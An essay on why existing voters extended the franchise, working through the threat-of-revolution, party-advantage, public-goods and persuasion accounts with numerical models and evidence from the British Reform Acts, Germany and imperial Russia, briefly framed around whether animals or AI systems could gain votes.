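# Why existing voters extended the franchise, and what that implies for animals and AI systems

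## Why those who hold the vote would share it

The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote in public elections. At the start of the nineteenth century, narrow elites ran public affairs in most countries. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) recounts that a hundred years later most Western countries let all men vote, and that votes for women followed soon after. Some of the old elites lost power in revolutions. In Britain, Sweden and several other countries, however, people who already had the vote, or who answered to those who did, extended it through ordinary legislation. The term "incumbent electorate" means those who hold the vote when the franchise changes, together with the representatives they elected. On a simple view of self-interest, the incumbent electorate should have refused to share the vote.

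### The median voter and the tax rate

A hypothetical country has five people, with yearly incomes of 100, 60, 30, 20 and 10, and only the three richest may vote. Its government does nothing except tax every income at the same rate and pay the proceeds back in five equal shares. The average income is 44, so the tax moves money from people who earn more than that to people who earn less.

The voters choose the tax rate by majority. The median voter, whose income is in the middle, decides the rate because neither the richer side nor the poorer side can win without that vote. Among the three voters, the median earns 60, loses from any tax, and so sets the rate at zero. If the other two can also vote, the median of the five earns 30 and wants a tax. At a rate of 50 per cent, the government collects 110 and gives 22 to each person, and the five incomes become 72, 52, 37, 32 and 27.

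Suppose the three original voters foresee this when someone proposes to admit the other two. The richest would lose 28 and the next richest 8, while the voter on 30 would gain 7, so the proposal would fail by two votes to one. Lizzeri and Persico note that in models of this kind, more than half of the elite would oppose an extension.

The example is a stripped-down version of Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, who also asked why the poor majority does not take everything. In the five-person country nothing stops it. The voter on 30 would push the rate to 100 per cent, and everyone would end up with 44. Meltzer and Richard let people choose how much to work, and people work less as the tax rises. If t is the tax rate, ȳ the average income and y_d the income of the decisive voter, that voter raises the rate only until

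ȳ + t · (dȳ/dt) = y_d

The left side is the extra revenue per head from a slightly higher rate, after allowing for people working less (dȳ/dt is negative). The right side is the extra tax that the decisive voter pays. A wider franchise therefore does not make all incomes equal. But once the decisive voter earns less than the average, each extension of the vote to poorer people lowers y_d and raises the tax.

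In a harsher version, politicians hand out money voter by voter and give none to people without votes. Each new voter then takes a share of a fixed total, and Lizzeri and Persico prove that under these conditions the whole elite, not just most of it, opposes extending the vote.

Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, call the puzzle a Tocquevillian paradox, after the French writer who in the 1830s tied the size of government to the spread of the vote. British politicians saw the problem too. Lord Elcho, a Liberal who fought the reform bill of 1866, said that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich" (quoted in Acemoglu and Robinson 2000, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*). The tax version of the puzzle is about class. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor, since women lived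 in rich and poor households alike. The general worry that newcomers want different things and may get them also applies to other groups.

### Who decides, and why a vote cannot settle it

A parliament chosen by the existing electorate usually made the decision. Aidt and Franck (2015) stress in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* that the British House of Commons that passed the Reform Act of 1832 was elected under rules that had stood for nearly two centuries. Members of a parliament have careers, party leaders and bargains to consider, so their votes are an imperfect guide to what their voters wanted. In Britain, the unelected House of Lords and king also had to consent.

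In some places, existing voters have decided directly whether to extend the franchise. Swiss men refused women the national vote in a referendum in 1959 and granted it in another in 1971. A referendum comes closest to the five-person example because each voter decides for himself.

Elsewhere, an outside power imposed the change. After the American Civil War, Congress made the defeated Southern states let Black men vote, and in 1990 Switzerland's highest court ordered the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden to let women vote on cantonal matters. We can learn little from these cases about why existing voters share the vote, because the local voters had not agreed to share it. The same is true of revolutions. In France in 1848, the monarchy had already collapsed when republican leaders, under pressure from workers in the streets of Paris, reluctantly gave all men the vote.

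A vote cannot settle which body ought to decide. In the example of the five people, admission fails by two to one if the three old voters decide, but passes by three to two if all five do. Majority rule cannot choose between these results, because counting a majority requires a list of voters, and a vote to settle that list would require another list, and so on. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius finds the name in Robert Dahl's work and notes how little had been written on the subject before Dahl and Frederick Whelan. A moral principle could settle who should vote, for instance that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but somebody would still have to put the principle into force. In practice, the people who already hold the vote have usually decided, so their motives matter.

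### The British Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884

Britain is the main test case for all the explanations. Parliament widened the franchise there in steps, without a revolution, and left good records of most of them. The figures in the table come from *Reform Acts*, by the historian J. A. Cannon.

| Act | Main groups admitted | Electorate before | Electorate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Town householders with property worth £10 a year; better-off tenant farmers in the counties | 435,000 (England and Wales) | 653,000 |
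| 1867 | Working-class householders in the towns | 1,056,000 (England and Wales) | about 1,994,000 |
| 1884 | Householders in the counties, including many farm labourers and miners | about 3 million (whole UK) | about 5 million |

Electorate figures for 1832 are uncertain because no register of voters existed before the Act. For England alone, Aidt and Franck report estimates of the old electorate ranging from 344,000, a count of people who actually voted, to 450,000. Either way, it was 2 or 3 per cent of the English population, and the Act raised it to between 4 and 6 per cent. Scotland's electorate grew far more proportionally, from 4,500 voters to 65,000.

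The famous 1832 Act enlarged the electorate by a smaller percentage than the Acts of 1867 and 1884. Roy Jenkins, in his life of Gladstone (excerpted on the Victorian Web), puts the growth at just under 50 per cent in 1832, just under 90 in 1867 and a little less than 60 in 1884. Much of the drama in 1832 concerned seats, as Parliament abolished 56 decayed boroughs and gave members to Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and other industrial towns that had none. The Act's preamble, reproduced in British Parliament's *Electoral Reform Bills*, mentions the wider franchise only after the correction of abuses and the redistribution of seats.

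The 1832 Reform Act still left most men without the vote. In *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, Spychal (2026) models each constituency and estimates that at most 16.6 per cent of adult men in the United Kingdom were on the register at the 1847 election (20.8 per cent in England and 7.5 per cent in Ireland). The true share was nearer 15 per cent, since some men qualified in several places and were counted more than once. Because rents varied, the same £10 rule let in up to a quarter of the men in Lambeth, in London, but no more than 9 per cent of those in Stoke.

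The 1867 Act still tied the vote to property, according to UK Parliament's *Second Reform Act 1867*, but it included all householders in the boroughs and lodgers who paid at least £10 a year in rent. By 1868 the register included 39 per cent of men in Wales but only 16 per cent in Ireland. The 1884 Act extended the borough rules to the countryside, but about 40 per cent of men and all women still had no vote, according to UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884*. Parliament gave the vote to women over 30 in 1918 and to women on equal terms with men in 1928.

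The three Acts are not equally puzzling. In 1832 the new voters were mostly middle-class, and the farm labourers whose riots had alarmed the countryside did not get the vote. A wealthy existing voter could support that Act and still expect people of property to control taxation. That was much harder to expect in 1867, when working men became the majority of voters in every urban constituency.

### Four accounts

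The five-person example assumes that existing voters can refuse without consequences, that income is all that divides them, that government only redistributes money, and that voters care only about their own finances. Each of the main explanations drops one of these assumptions.

- **Threat account:** incumbents granted votes to prevent revolution or serious unrest, because the poor would not have believed a mere promise of future benefits (the commitment problem).
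- **Party account:** a party or faction granted votes because it expected the new voters to help it win.
- **Public-goods account:** a majority of existing voters gained from a wider franchise, because it turned politicians from favours for chosen voters to services that benefit everyone, such as sewers and clean water.
- **Persuasion account:** enough incumbents came to think exclusion wrong, or came to care about the excluded.

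Acemoglu and Robinson defend the threat account, and Lizzeri and Persico defend the public-goods account. Llavador and Oxoby defend a version of the party account in which landowners and industrialists look for allies among people without the vote. None of them claims to have a complete explanation. Lizzeri and Persico call their model complementary to the threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson reject persuasion as the main reason for admitting poor men, but think a change in social values mostly explains votes for British women. The explanation may also differ by group. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, compared franchise extensions across the world and concluded that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it, while the parties that then organised them used women's suffrage to gain an advantage in elections.

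The accounts can be tested against each other because they differ on when reform comes, who supports it and what policy follows. If fear drove reform, it should come during unrest or soon after. If party advantage drove it, reform should come when a party that expects to gain has the votes to legislate. On the public-goods account, reform should follow a rise in the value of common services. Cholera, which killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32, caused such a rise in British cities. Persuasion could produce reform in a quiet year, provided that opinion had shifted first.

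The supporters of reform should also differ from one account to another. Frightened incumbents would back reform regardless of party, and most readily where the danger was close. If party calculation drove reform, incumbents would split according to which party expected to win the new votes. Under the public-goods account, reform would be supported by voters whom politicians do not court with favours and opposed by the swing voters who receive those favours. Persuaded incumbents might vote for reform even if it left them somewhat worse off, which none of the other accounts predicts.

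The threat account implies that extending the vote moves money to the new voters, while the public-goods account implies more spending on common services without larger handouts. The party account implies that policy should follow the programme of the party that extended the vote. Llavador and Oxoby give the example of Chile, where conservatives enfranchised poorer rural people in 1874 and policy then favoured farm and mineral exports over the towns. The persuasion account implies nothing definite about the budget.

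Policy changes after a reform are the weakest of these tests. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, but that period includes the First World War. Lizzeri and Persico answer that poor relief shrank after 1832. Przeworski objects to all evidence of this kind because it treats whatever followed a reform as its consequence.

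### Leverage and voting back

Leverage is any means an excluded group has of making incumbents worse off for excluding it or better off for including it. Workers who can riot or strike have leverage. So does a group whose future votes a party wants, because it can use a newly granted vote to reward those who granted it, or "return the favor", as Acemoglu and Robinson put it. This second kind of leverage, voting back, works only if incumbents expect the reward before they grant the vote.

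Only the persuasion account requires nothing of the excluded. The threat account requires that they be able to harm those who hold the vote. The usual party account requires that they later vote for the party that enfranchised them, although in Llavador and Oxoby's version they need not be grateful, only want the same policies as their sponsors. The public-goods account is less obvious. Lizzeri and Persico say that the excluded need no power over the elite in their model, which is true before the reform. Afterwards, though, the new voters must respond to what politicians offer. Politicians then have less reason to campaign with favours because there are too many votes to buy, and a being that could not compare promises would add nothing to that pressure.

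This difference matters greatly for animals, because they cannot organise a revolt or cast a ballot. If a proxy (a human who votes or speaks on their behalf) did so for them, politicians would be courting the proxy. Whether AI systems would be equally powerless is disputed. History offers a precedent for admitting beings that can neither pressure nor reward incumbents only if persuasion alone has sometimes been enough. The British Acts cannot settle whether it has, since the working men they admitted could riot, strike and reward politicians with their votes. Even the campaigners for women's suffrage, who were not seen as a revolutionary threat, cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations.

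## Votes granted to prevent revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a rich elite may fail to prevent a revolt by promising the poor money. The elite can stop paying once the danger has passed, which makes payments look less costly than extending the vote but also gives the poor reason not to believe the promise. This is a commitment problem, because the elite cannot bind itself to keep paying. Extending the vote avoids the problem because poor voters can then set taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolt.

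### How the model works

The model has a rich elite who hold the vote and a poor majority who do not. Everyone owns some capital, which here includes land and skills as well as equipment, but the rich own more. As in the five-person country, the government's only role is to tax all incomes at one rate and pay the money back in equal shares.

The poor cannot revolt whenever they like. In each period there is a probability q that conditions favour a revolution, whatever happened in the period before. At all other times, a revolution would destroy the whole economy, so nobody attempts one. Each period then runs in the same order:

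1. Everyone learns whether a revolution is possible.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does not, it sets the tax rate itself.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they do not revolt and they have the vote, they set the tax rate.
4. People put their capital to work and receive their incomes.

Acemoglu and Robinson treat each group as a single player. They argue that a poor person has no reason to stay home and let others take the risks, because the rebels can deny a share of the gains to anyone who did not join. They mention but set aside the possibility that each poor person holds back because he expects the others to.

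### A worked example

Suppose the poor are 80 per cent of the population and own 1 unit of capital each, while the rich own 11 units each. The average is 3. People can use their capital in the market, where each unit earns 1 a year, or at home, where it earns 0.5 and the government cannot tax it. This caps the tax at 50 per cent, because at any higher rate everyone would move their capital home and the tax would raise nothing.

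With no tax, a poor person has an income of 1 a year and a rich person 11. If the poor win the vote, they set the tax at 50 per cent. A poor person then keeps 0.5 and gets 1.5 from the government, for a total of 2. A rich person keeps 5.5 and gets the same 1.5, for a total of 7. A revolution would give the poor all the capital but destroy 60 per cent of it, leaving each poor person with an income of 1.5 and the rich with nothing. The poor therefore prefer the vote to revolution, and revolution to the status quo.

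The elite would rather pay the 50 per cent tax only in years when a revolution is possible. A poor person would then have an income of 2 in those years and 1 in the others. Suppose people give each year's income 0.9 times the weight of the previous year's. The present year then carries a tenth of the weight, and all later years together carry nine tenths. A revolution is already possible when the elite makes the offer, so the poor are sure to get the extra 1 this year. In each later year they get it with probability q. The offer is therefore worth a weighted average of 1 + 0.1 + 0.9q a year.

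The table gives all four outcomes. In the formulas, A and B are what capital earns in the market and at home, h is a poor person's capital, H is the average capital, λ is the share of people who are poor, µ is the share of the economy that survives a revolution, and β is the discount factor, 0.9.

| Outcome | Formula for a poor person | Poor person, per year | Rich person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
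| No vote and no tax | Ah | 1.0 | 11 |
| Revolution | µAH/λ | 1.5 | 0 |
| Votes for all | Bh + (A − B)H | 2.0 | 7 |
| Tax and transfers only when a revolution is possible | Bh + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − h) | 1.1 + 0.9q | 10.6 − 3.6q |

Transfers prevent a revolution only if they are worth at least 1.5 to the poor, which is what the poor would get by revolting. The best transfers the elite can offer are worth 1.1 + 0.9q, where q is the chance that a revolution is possible in a given year, so q must be at least 0.44. If a revolution is possible one year in five, the best transfers are worth only 1.28. The poor would rather revolt, so the elite grants the vote, which leaves it with 7 instead of the nothing it would have after a revolution. If a revolution is possible three years in five, the best transfers are worth 1.64, which is more than the elite needs to offer. A tax of 39 per cent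 in the years when a revolution is possible is then enough to prevent one.

The threshold depends on how unequal the country is. If the rich owned 16 units each instead of 11, the poor would gain more from a revolution, and transfers would fail to prevent one at any q below 0.63. If the rich owned only 6, a revolution would leave the poor no better off, and the elite could ignore them. Extending the vote also prevents revolution only if voters can redistribute enough. If capital earned 0.8 at home, voters could not raise the tax above 20 per cent, a poor person in a democracy would get 1.4, and the poor would revolt even if the elite offered them the vote.

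Acemoglu and Robinson add a version in which people can invest. At first only the rich can afford to, so inequality grows until unrest forces the elite to share the vote. The new voters then tax the rich, the poor begin to invest as well, and inequality falls. British figures follow this path. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person has all the income, inequality rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871 and fell to 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall to the growing number of skilled workers, and they warn that nineteenth-century income data are not very reliable.

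### Why constant unrest can keep the vote away

The threshold implies that poor people who are organised well enough to threaten revolution nearly every year are less likely to get the vote than those who can do so only occasionally. The poor can believe the elite's promise to keep paying them because the elite knows it will face the same threat next year. In the example, if a revolution is possible every year, a permanent tax of 25 per cent gives the poor the 1.5 they could get by revolting. The rich keep 9, compared with 7 in a democracy.

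Acemoglu and Robinson stated this result as Proposition 1 and have since published a correction, on which Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020) comment in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*. In the original proposition, the elite grants the vote the first time a revolution becomes possible, whenever q is below the threshold. The example shows why this cannot hold for every q below the threshold. Suppose q = 0.2 and the poor are sure that the elite will grant the vote at the next unrest. They would accept a transfer now and wait, because a transfer this year and the vote a few years later are worth an average of 1.74 a year, more than the 1.5 from revolting. Knowing this, the elite would pay the transfer and keep the vote to itself. It would have the same reason to delay again at the next unrest, so the poor would have been wrong to wait.

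The poor refuse to wait for the next unrest only when q is below about 0.07, because only then is it too far away. Between 0.07 and 0.44, each side could exploit any fixed rule the other followed, so both choose at random, with some options more likely than others. At q = 0.2, the elite grants the vote in about one unrest out of four. When it offers only money, the poor revolt about one time in eight. The threshold is still 0.44, and over this range the elite still becomes less willing to grant the vote as unrest becomes more frequent. But reform is no longer certain below the threshold, and revolutions sometimes happen.

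The gamble arises because the vote in this model is all or nothing. It gives the poor 2.0 when 1.5 would have kept the peace, so the elite is always tempted to delay. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, let the elite choose how much representation to grant, meaning the probability that the majority rather than the elite decides policy in a given period. The elite then grants just enough to make revolution pointless, and the poor gain nothing by waiting. The amount is

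ρ = 1 − κ / (δ(1 − q))

where κ is the share of the economy that a revolution destroys and δ is the discount factor. If a revolution destroys 40 per cent and δ is 0.9, the majority decides policy 44 per cent of the time when q is 0.2, 26 per cent when q is 0.4, and never once q reaches 0.56. The surprising result survives in this version, as a matter of degree.

The argument is weaker if people can respond to past behaviour. In the main model, players consider only present conditions, but Acemoglu and Robinson drop this restriction in an appendix. The elite can then credibly promise to keep paying something in quiet years, because if it ever stops, the poor will reject money at the next unrest and the elite will have to extend the vote. In the example, the value of q below which only the vote will satisfy the poor falls from 0.44 to about 0.09. At q = 0.2, where the poor previously would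 not settle for money, they would now accept a tax of 50 per cent in dangerous years and about 15 per cent in quiet ones. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the results as similar. The direction is the same, but the range in which only the vote will do is four fifths smaller, so the commitment problem is serious mainly where unrest is rare or where the poor cannot punish the elite for breaking its promise.

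### The dispute over Germany

Acemoglu and Robinson use the surprising result to explain why Germany differed from Britain and France. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had a strong labour movement and the largest left-wing party in Europe, the Social Democrats. On their account, Germany's rulers nonetheless held on to power and created a welfare state, beginning with the social insurance that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced in the 1880s. Because German workers were a constant threat, they could trust the benefits to continue, whereas British and French workers were less organised and needed the vote as a guarantee.

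In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski objects that Germany introduced broad male suffrage when it unified, before any of these benefits. He considers it ad hoc to dismiss this suffrage as ineffective. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Bismarck's insurance programmes redistributed very little. If both are right, the German elite gave workers the vote but little money, which is the reverse of what the model requires.

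Acemoglu and Robinson answer the first objection in their original article. They acknowledge that German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but point out that landlords controlled the voting in the countryside and that parliament could not appoint ministers. This point has some force, because a vote for a parliament that cannot choose the government guarantees little. Przeworski himself has written elsewhere that elites could weaken the effect of a broad suffrage with "filters" such as public and indirect voting. Prussia, by far the largest German state, kept unequal voting rules for its own parliament, and Ziblatt (2011) analyses the vote that defeated a bill to democratise them just before the First World War.

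This answer would also disqualify much of the British evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson count the Reform Act of 1832 as a real extension of the franchise, although they report that corruption and intimidation of voters continued until the Ballot Act of 1872 and a law against corrupt practices in 1883. The answer also fails to address Lindert's point, because a transfer that moves hardly any money cannot be what persuaded workers not to revolt.

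Bismarck's policy did not win the workers over either. *How Bismarck's Welfare Reform Boosted Support for the Socialist Movement*, from the Berlin School of Economics, describes a study by Felix Kersting, which found that public health insurance strengthened the party Bismarck wanted to weaken. This is consistent with the model, in which the elite's promise is believable only while the workers remain a threat. But Bismarck's wish to weaken the party suggests that he was not following the model's reasoning. A ruler who expected to keep workers quiet by paying them forever would have had no need to break their party.

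Acemoglu and Robinson also remark in their conclusion that social security is harder to cut than other kinds of redistribution. If so, German workers could have trusted the insurance because it was hard to abolish. This explanation doesn't depend on workers being able to threaten a revolt often (a high q) or on the suffrage being weak.

The end of the German Empire fits the model better. In 1918 the army collapsed, some of its units mutinied, and full democracy followed within months. In the example, suppose q is 0.6 and transfers are preventing a revolution. If a revolution would now destroy 55 per cent of the economy instead of 60, it is worth 1.69 to each poor person, more than the 1.64 from the best transfers. The elite must then grant the vote, even though the poor are no better organised than before.

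### A test in the Russian countryside

Germany is a single case, and it differs from Britain and France in too many ways to be a good test of the prediction. Dower and colleagues tested it across several hundred districts of imperial Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the zemstvos, local assemblies that could levy taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed the number of seats for peasants, nobles and urban property owners in each district, and the peasants' share varied widely. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about unrest, peasants should have received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often.

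Peasants received a smaller share of seats in districts that had more frequent unrest between 1851 and 1863. Something else might have caused both the unrest and the small share of seats, so Dower and colleagues repeated the comparison in two ways. One used only the differences in unrest that they could trace to how common serfdom had been in a district, and the other used only those they could trace to how evenly the district was divided between rival religions. Both comparisons produced much the same result.

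A second test went against the model. Frequent unrest should have brought peasants more benefits in districts without an assembly (zemstvo), because the threat of unrest was their only means of getting anything from the state there. Dower and colleagues measured benefits by the growth of rural schools and found that unrest brought peasants fewer benefits where they had no assembly. So the seats followed the predicted pattern, but apparently not because frequent unrest had made the government's promises believable.

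They suggest two other reasons. Officials may have feared that seats would give rebellious peasants a base for causing more trouble. Or the central government, which paid for the troops, may have favoured local nobles in unruly districts to encourage them to keep order. On either explanation, a group can lose representation because it frightens those in power. The Russian case differs from the British one, though, because the tsar had no electorate to answer to, and in most districts the peasants got only a minority of the seats.

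### The assumptions that matter most

In the model, any revolution the poor attempt succeeds. If a revolution could fail and leave them with nothing, they would need more than a two-in-three chance of winning to prefer it to the example's status quo. A group with poor odds would get neither the vote nor the money. The threat account therefore applies to groups that could probably win a fight, or whose opponents believe they could.

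Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can withdraw the vote once the poor have it. If the elite could take it back as soon as the unrest was over, the vote would be worth 1.1 + 0.9q, the same as the transfers, and could not prevent a revolution that the transfers had failed to prevent. They defend the assumption by arguing that people become harder to exclude once they have formed political parties. But their own account of France includes a counterexample, since the government disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850.

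Land, like the vote, is hard to take back once given, so an elite that can redistribute property permanently may never need to share political power. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared that Communists would exploit rural unrest. Neither became a democracy until much later. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the land let poor families build up their own wealth, so inequality stopped growing and later unrest was easier to contain.

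The elite in the model cannot use force. Carles Boix made repression central to his *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), where the rich compare the cost of putting down the poor with the cost of being taxed by them. In the worked example, democracy costs each rich person 4 a year, or 6 in the more unequal variant, where the rich own 16 units. If repression cost each of them 5, they would grant the vote in the first country and use force in the second. Boix therefore expects organised pressure from the poor to bring democracy only where inequality is fairly low. For Acemoglu and Robinson, higher inequality makes the vote harder to avoid. All three agree that there is little pressure for change in very equal countries. They disagree about what happens in very unequal ones, and that disagreement depends on how much repression costs the rich.

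*Endogenous Enfranchisement When Group Preferences Conflict* (2001), by John Conley and Akram Temimi, extends the threat account beyond conflicts over income. Its model covers groups that disagree about any kind of policy, where those without the vote can harm those who have it. The account can therefore apply to groups divided by religion, race or sex.

### "Reforming to preserve"

The most quoted evidence that British politicians extended the vote to prevent revolution comes from Earl Grey, whose government passed the Reform Act of 1832. In his first speech to the House of Lords as prime minister, on 22 November 1830, he said, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." He added that he meant to act on the principle of "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

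Acemoglu and Robinson quote these lines as proof that fear of revolution lay behind the Act. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the quotation against Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, and found that Acemoglu and Robinson had put the speech in the wrong year and joined it to a remark against universal suffrage from a November 1831 newspaper. These errors hardly affect the argument, because Grey also opposed universal suffrage in Parliament.

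Osborne's main objection is that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including votes for all men, rather than an uprising. Osborne thinks Grey hoped that a modest reform would satisfy the public and make the larger one unnecessary. The rest of the passage supports this reading. Grey said that people who would reject a moderate measure "expect revolution and not reform", which makes better sense if revolution is a bigger change to the constitution. But farm labourers were rioting across southern England that autumn, and in the same speech Grey tied public confidence in Parliament to the "safety of the country", so his listeners would almost certainly have thought of an uprising too.

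Even if Grey did fear an uprising, his reform did not fit the model. In the model, the vote calms the poor because it gives them control of taxation. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that an extension which leaves the poor in a minority has "no commitment value". The 1832 Act left out the labourers who had rioted, and Grey did not want them to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that one could add a middle class to the model and let the franchise grow in stages.

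One of the Act's radical opponents had already described how a partial reform could prevent a revolution, in an open letter that the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a newspaper for working people, printed in November 1831. The letter compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. They cannot take him to court, so they agree to pester him together until he pays. He pays in full the five strongest and cleverest, who represent the middle class, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. According to the letter, the aristocracy had been in real danger as long as the middle and working classes demanded reform together.

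On this view, the threat of revolution was real, and the elite responded by splitting the alliance behind it. The elite promised nothing to those still without the vote, and had less to fear from them once their allies had left. This account explains who got the vote in 1832 better than the original model does. It also implies that the weaker members of a threatening coalition may gain nothing.

The model fits later reforms more closely, because they gave the vote to the people who were protesting. In Sweden, a coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats proposed full male suffrage in 1917, but a Conservative-controlled chamber rejected it. The Conservatives gave way in November 1918, amid revolution in Russia and Germany and street protests by Swedish workers.

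Britain's 1867 Act has a similar history. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to the better-off part of the working class, arguing that this would prevent a revival of radicalism, but the country was calm and the House of Commons was not interested. By 1866 a sharp economic downturn had caused hardship and a new Reform League was organising demonstrations. A crowd rioted in Hyde Park that July, and Parliament passed the Act the following year. Viscount Cranborne, a leading Conservative, saw the struggle over reform as "a battle not of parties, but of classes". But the parties were also competing with each other. The Conservatives had helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, took office as a result, and then passed a more radical bill of their own.

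## Votes granted to win elections

The Hyde Park riot may explain why British politicians took up reform in 1867, but it does not explain why each party worked so hard to stop the other from passing it. The party account starts from that rivalry and explains reform as a way for parties to win elections. A party that expects new voters to support it out of gratitude takes a risk, since nobody can make them do so. Llavador and Oxoby defend a version that avoids this problem, because the party relies instead on interests it shares with the new voters.

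### Looking for allies among the excluded

A hypothetical country has 100 voters. Sixty side with the landowners, who want low taxes, and 40 with the industrialists, who want the government to tax and spend on railways, schools and a national market. Workers have no vote. If the government gives 60 workers the vote and 45 of them side with the industrialists, the industrialists' share rises from 40 per cent to 53 (85 voters out of 160). At this three-to-one split, the industrialists gain a majority once a little over 40 workers can vote. If the new voters split evenly, the industrialists remain a minority however many workers are admitted.

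In Llavador and Oxoby's model, both parties promise whatever the median voter wants, and each then has an even chance of winning. The industrialists' party can therefore win office with 40 voters out of 100, but only by promising the landowners' policy. Once in office, it can also decide who votes next time. After the reform, its chance of winning is still even, but both parties now have to promise railways and schools. A party in this model therefore extends the vote to get its policy adopted, whoever wins.

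In the full model, the government spends the income tax to make industry more productive. Landowners gain nothing from this and want no tax. Industrialists want some tax, and factory workers want a higher one than the typical industrialist does, because their wages rise. Farm workers gain only indirectly, when others leave for the factories and farm wages rise, so they want a lower tax than factory workers do, and possibly none. Landowners and industrialists can always vote. A worker can vote only if he earns more than a minimum, which the governing party sets before each election.

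The industrialists' party lowers this minimum until the median voter is the median industrialist. It stops there because admitting more factory workers would push the tax above the rate it wants. The landowners' party gains nothing from extending the vote gradually, because factory workers earn more than farm workers and a slightly lower minimum would admit only its opponents. It therefore admits either all the workers or none. Admitting them all helps the party only if industrialists already outnumber landowners and there are enough farm workers opposed to the tax to outweigh the factory workers.

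In the example, the landowners have 75 votes out of 160 after the industrialists' reform. Suppose another 100 people, all farm labourers, still cannot vote, and 80 of them would side with the landowners. If the landowners' party came to power, it could take the vote back from the factory workers and return to 60 out of 100. Or it could admit the farm labourers and have 155 out of 260, which is almost the same share. The party would have little reason to care whether it purged voters or introduced universal suffrage.

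The model can therefore explain why governments have sometimes taken votes away. Canada's Conservatives, who wanted protection from American trade, narrowed the franchise in 1885, excluding many settlers from the United States. The Liberals reversed much of this in 1898. Under the model, the electorate can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In Swedish towns, the share of men with the vote rose from 21 to 45 per cent between 1872 and 1908, although the law did not change, because wages rose past the minimum required to vote.

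Germany is the best case for Llavador and Oxoby's party account, and its early suffrage is hard to explain as a response to a threat. Bismarck gave all men the vote in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the new empire in 1871. His opponents were the liberals, who were strongest among the wealthy in the towns. He expected peasants, loyal to the king and to their landlords, to outvote the liberals. He had little to fear from German workers, who did not have a united movement until 1875. Acemoglu and Robinson discount this suffrage because landlords controlled the rural vote, but on the party account Bismarck granted it because of that control, so the peasants did not need to threaten anyone.

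### Eleven countries

Llavador and Oxoby expect a country to extend the vote step by step, and to grow quickly, when economic interests divide the elite, landowners are politically weak, and there are many industrial workers. They compare this prediction with the history of eleven countries, mostly between 1850 and the First World War. The table shows how they classify ten of these countries.

| Situation | What the model implies | Countries |
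|---|---|---|
| Landowners dominate, or the elite is united | Few people get the vote; slow growth | France, Italy, Spain; Germany before 1867, Chile before 1874, Canada before 1898, Argentina before 1912 |
| The elite is divided, but there are few industrial workers | Conservatives grant a wide suffrage; slow growth | Germany after 1867, Chile after 1874, Argentina after 1912 |
| All three conditions hold | Liberals extend the vote in steps; fast growth | Britain, Sweden, Switzerland |

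The eleventh country is Denmark, where the Liberals came to power in 1901. Their leader, J. C. Christensen, then blocked any change to the electoral system that would have helped the Social Democrats. The model implies that a liberal party will do this when it already has the voters it needs.

Some of the classifications are hard to accept. Llavador and Oxoby class Germany after 1867 as a slow grower, yet its industry expanded so fast that its steel output overtook Britain's in the 1890s. They date mass enfranchisement in Italy to after the First World War, missing the 1912 reform that almost trebled the electorate. Three of the countries also change category in the year of a major reform, so their classification partly depends on the outcome it is supposed to explain. The comparison is better evidence that parties used the franchise for their own purposes than that the three conditions determine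 when they do so.

### The Conservatives and the Act of 1867

The Liberal bill of 1866 would have relaxed the property qualification for voting. The Conservatives, whom Benjamin Disraeli led in the House of Commons, could defeat it only with the help of a group of right-wing Liberals who also thought it too generous. Lord Derby then formed a Conservative government, although his party had only 290 seats to its opponents' 360.

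Disraeli first offered a smaller extension than the Liberals had, but could not get a majority for it. He then proposed a wider one and accepted Liberal amendments that widened it further. The most important amendment, from the Liberal backbencher Grosvenor Hodgkinson, gave the vote to tenants whose landlords paid their local taxes for them. This added several hundred thousand voters.

Historians disagree about what Disraeli and Derby wanted. Gertrude Himmelfarb, writing in 1966, thought the Conservatives expected working men to respect their social superiors and vote Conservative, and so feared a large popular electorate less than many Liberals did. Maurice Cowling, whose book on the Act came out in 1967, emphasised manoeuvres within Parliament. On his reading, Conservative members supported Disraeli because, if his bill failed, the Liberals would return to power and pass reform on terms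 the Conservatives thought worse. They could support the bill for that reason even if they didn't expect the new voters to favour them.

Acemoglu and Robinson object that if the Conservatives were trying to win votes, they went about it badly. They lost the 1868 election. Their support was mainly in the countryside, where landlords could still see how their tenants voted, but the Act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the Liberals lost in 1885, after their own 1884 reform. This example is weaker, because the Liberals won the most seats that year, though not a majority.

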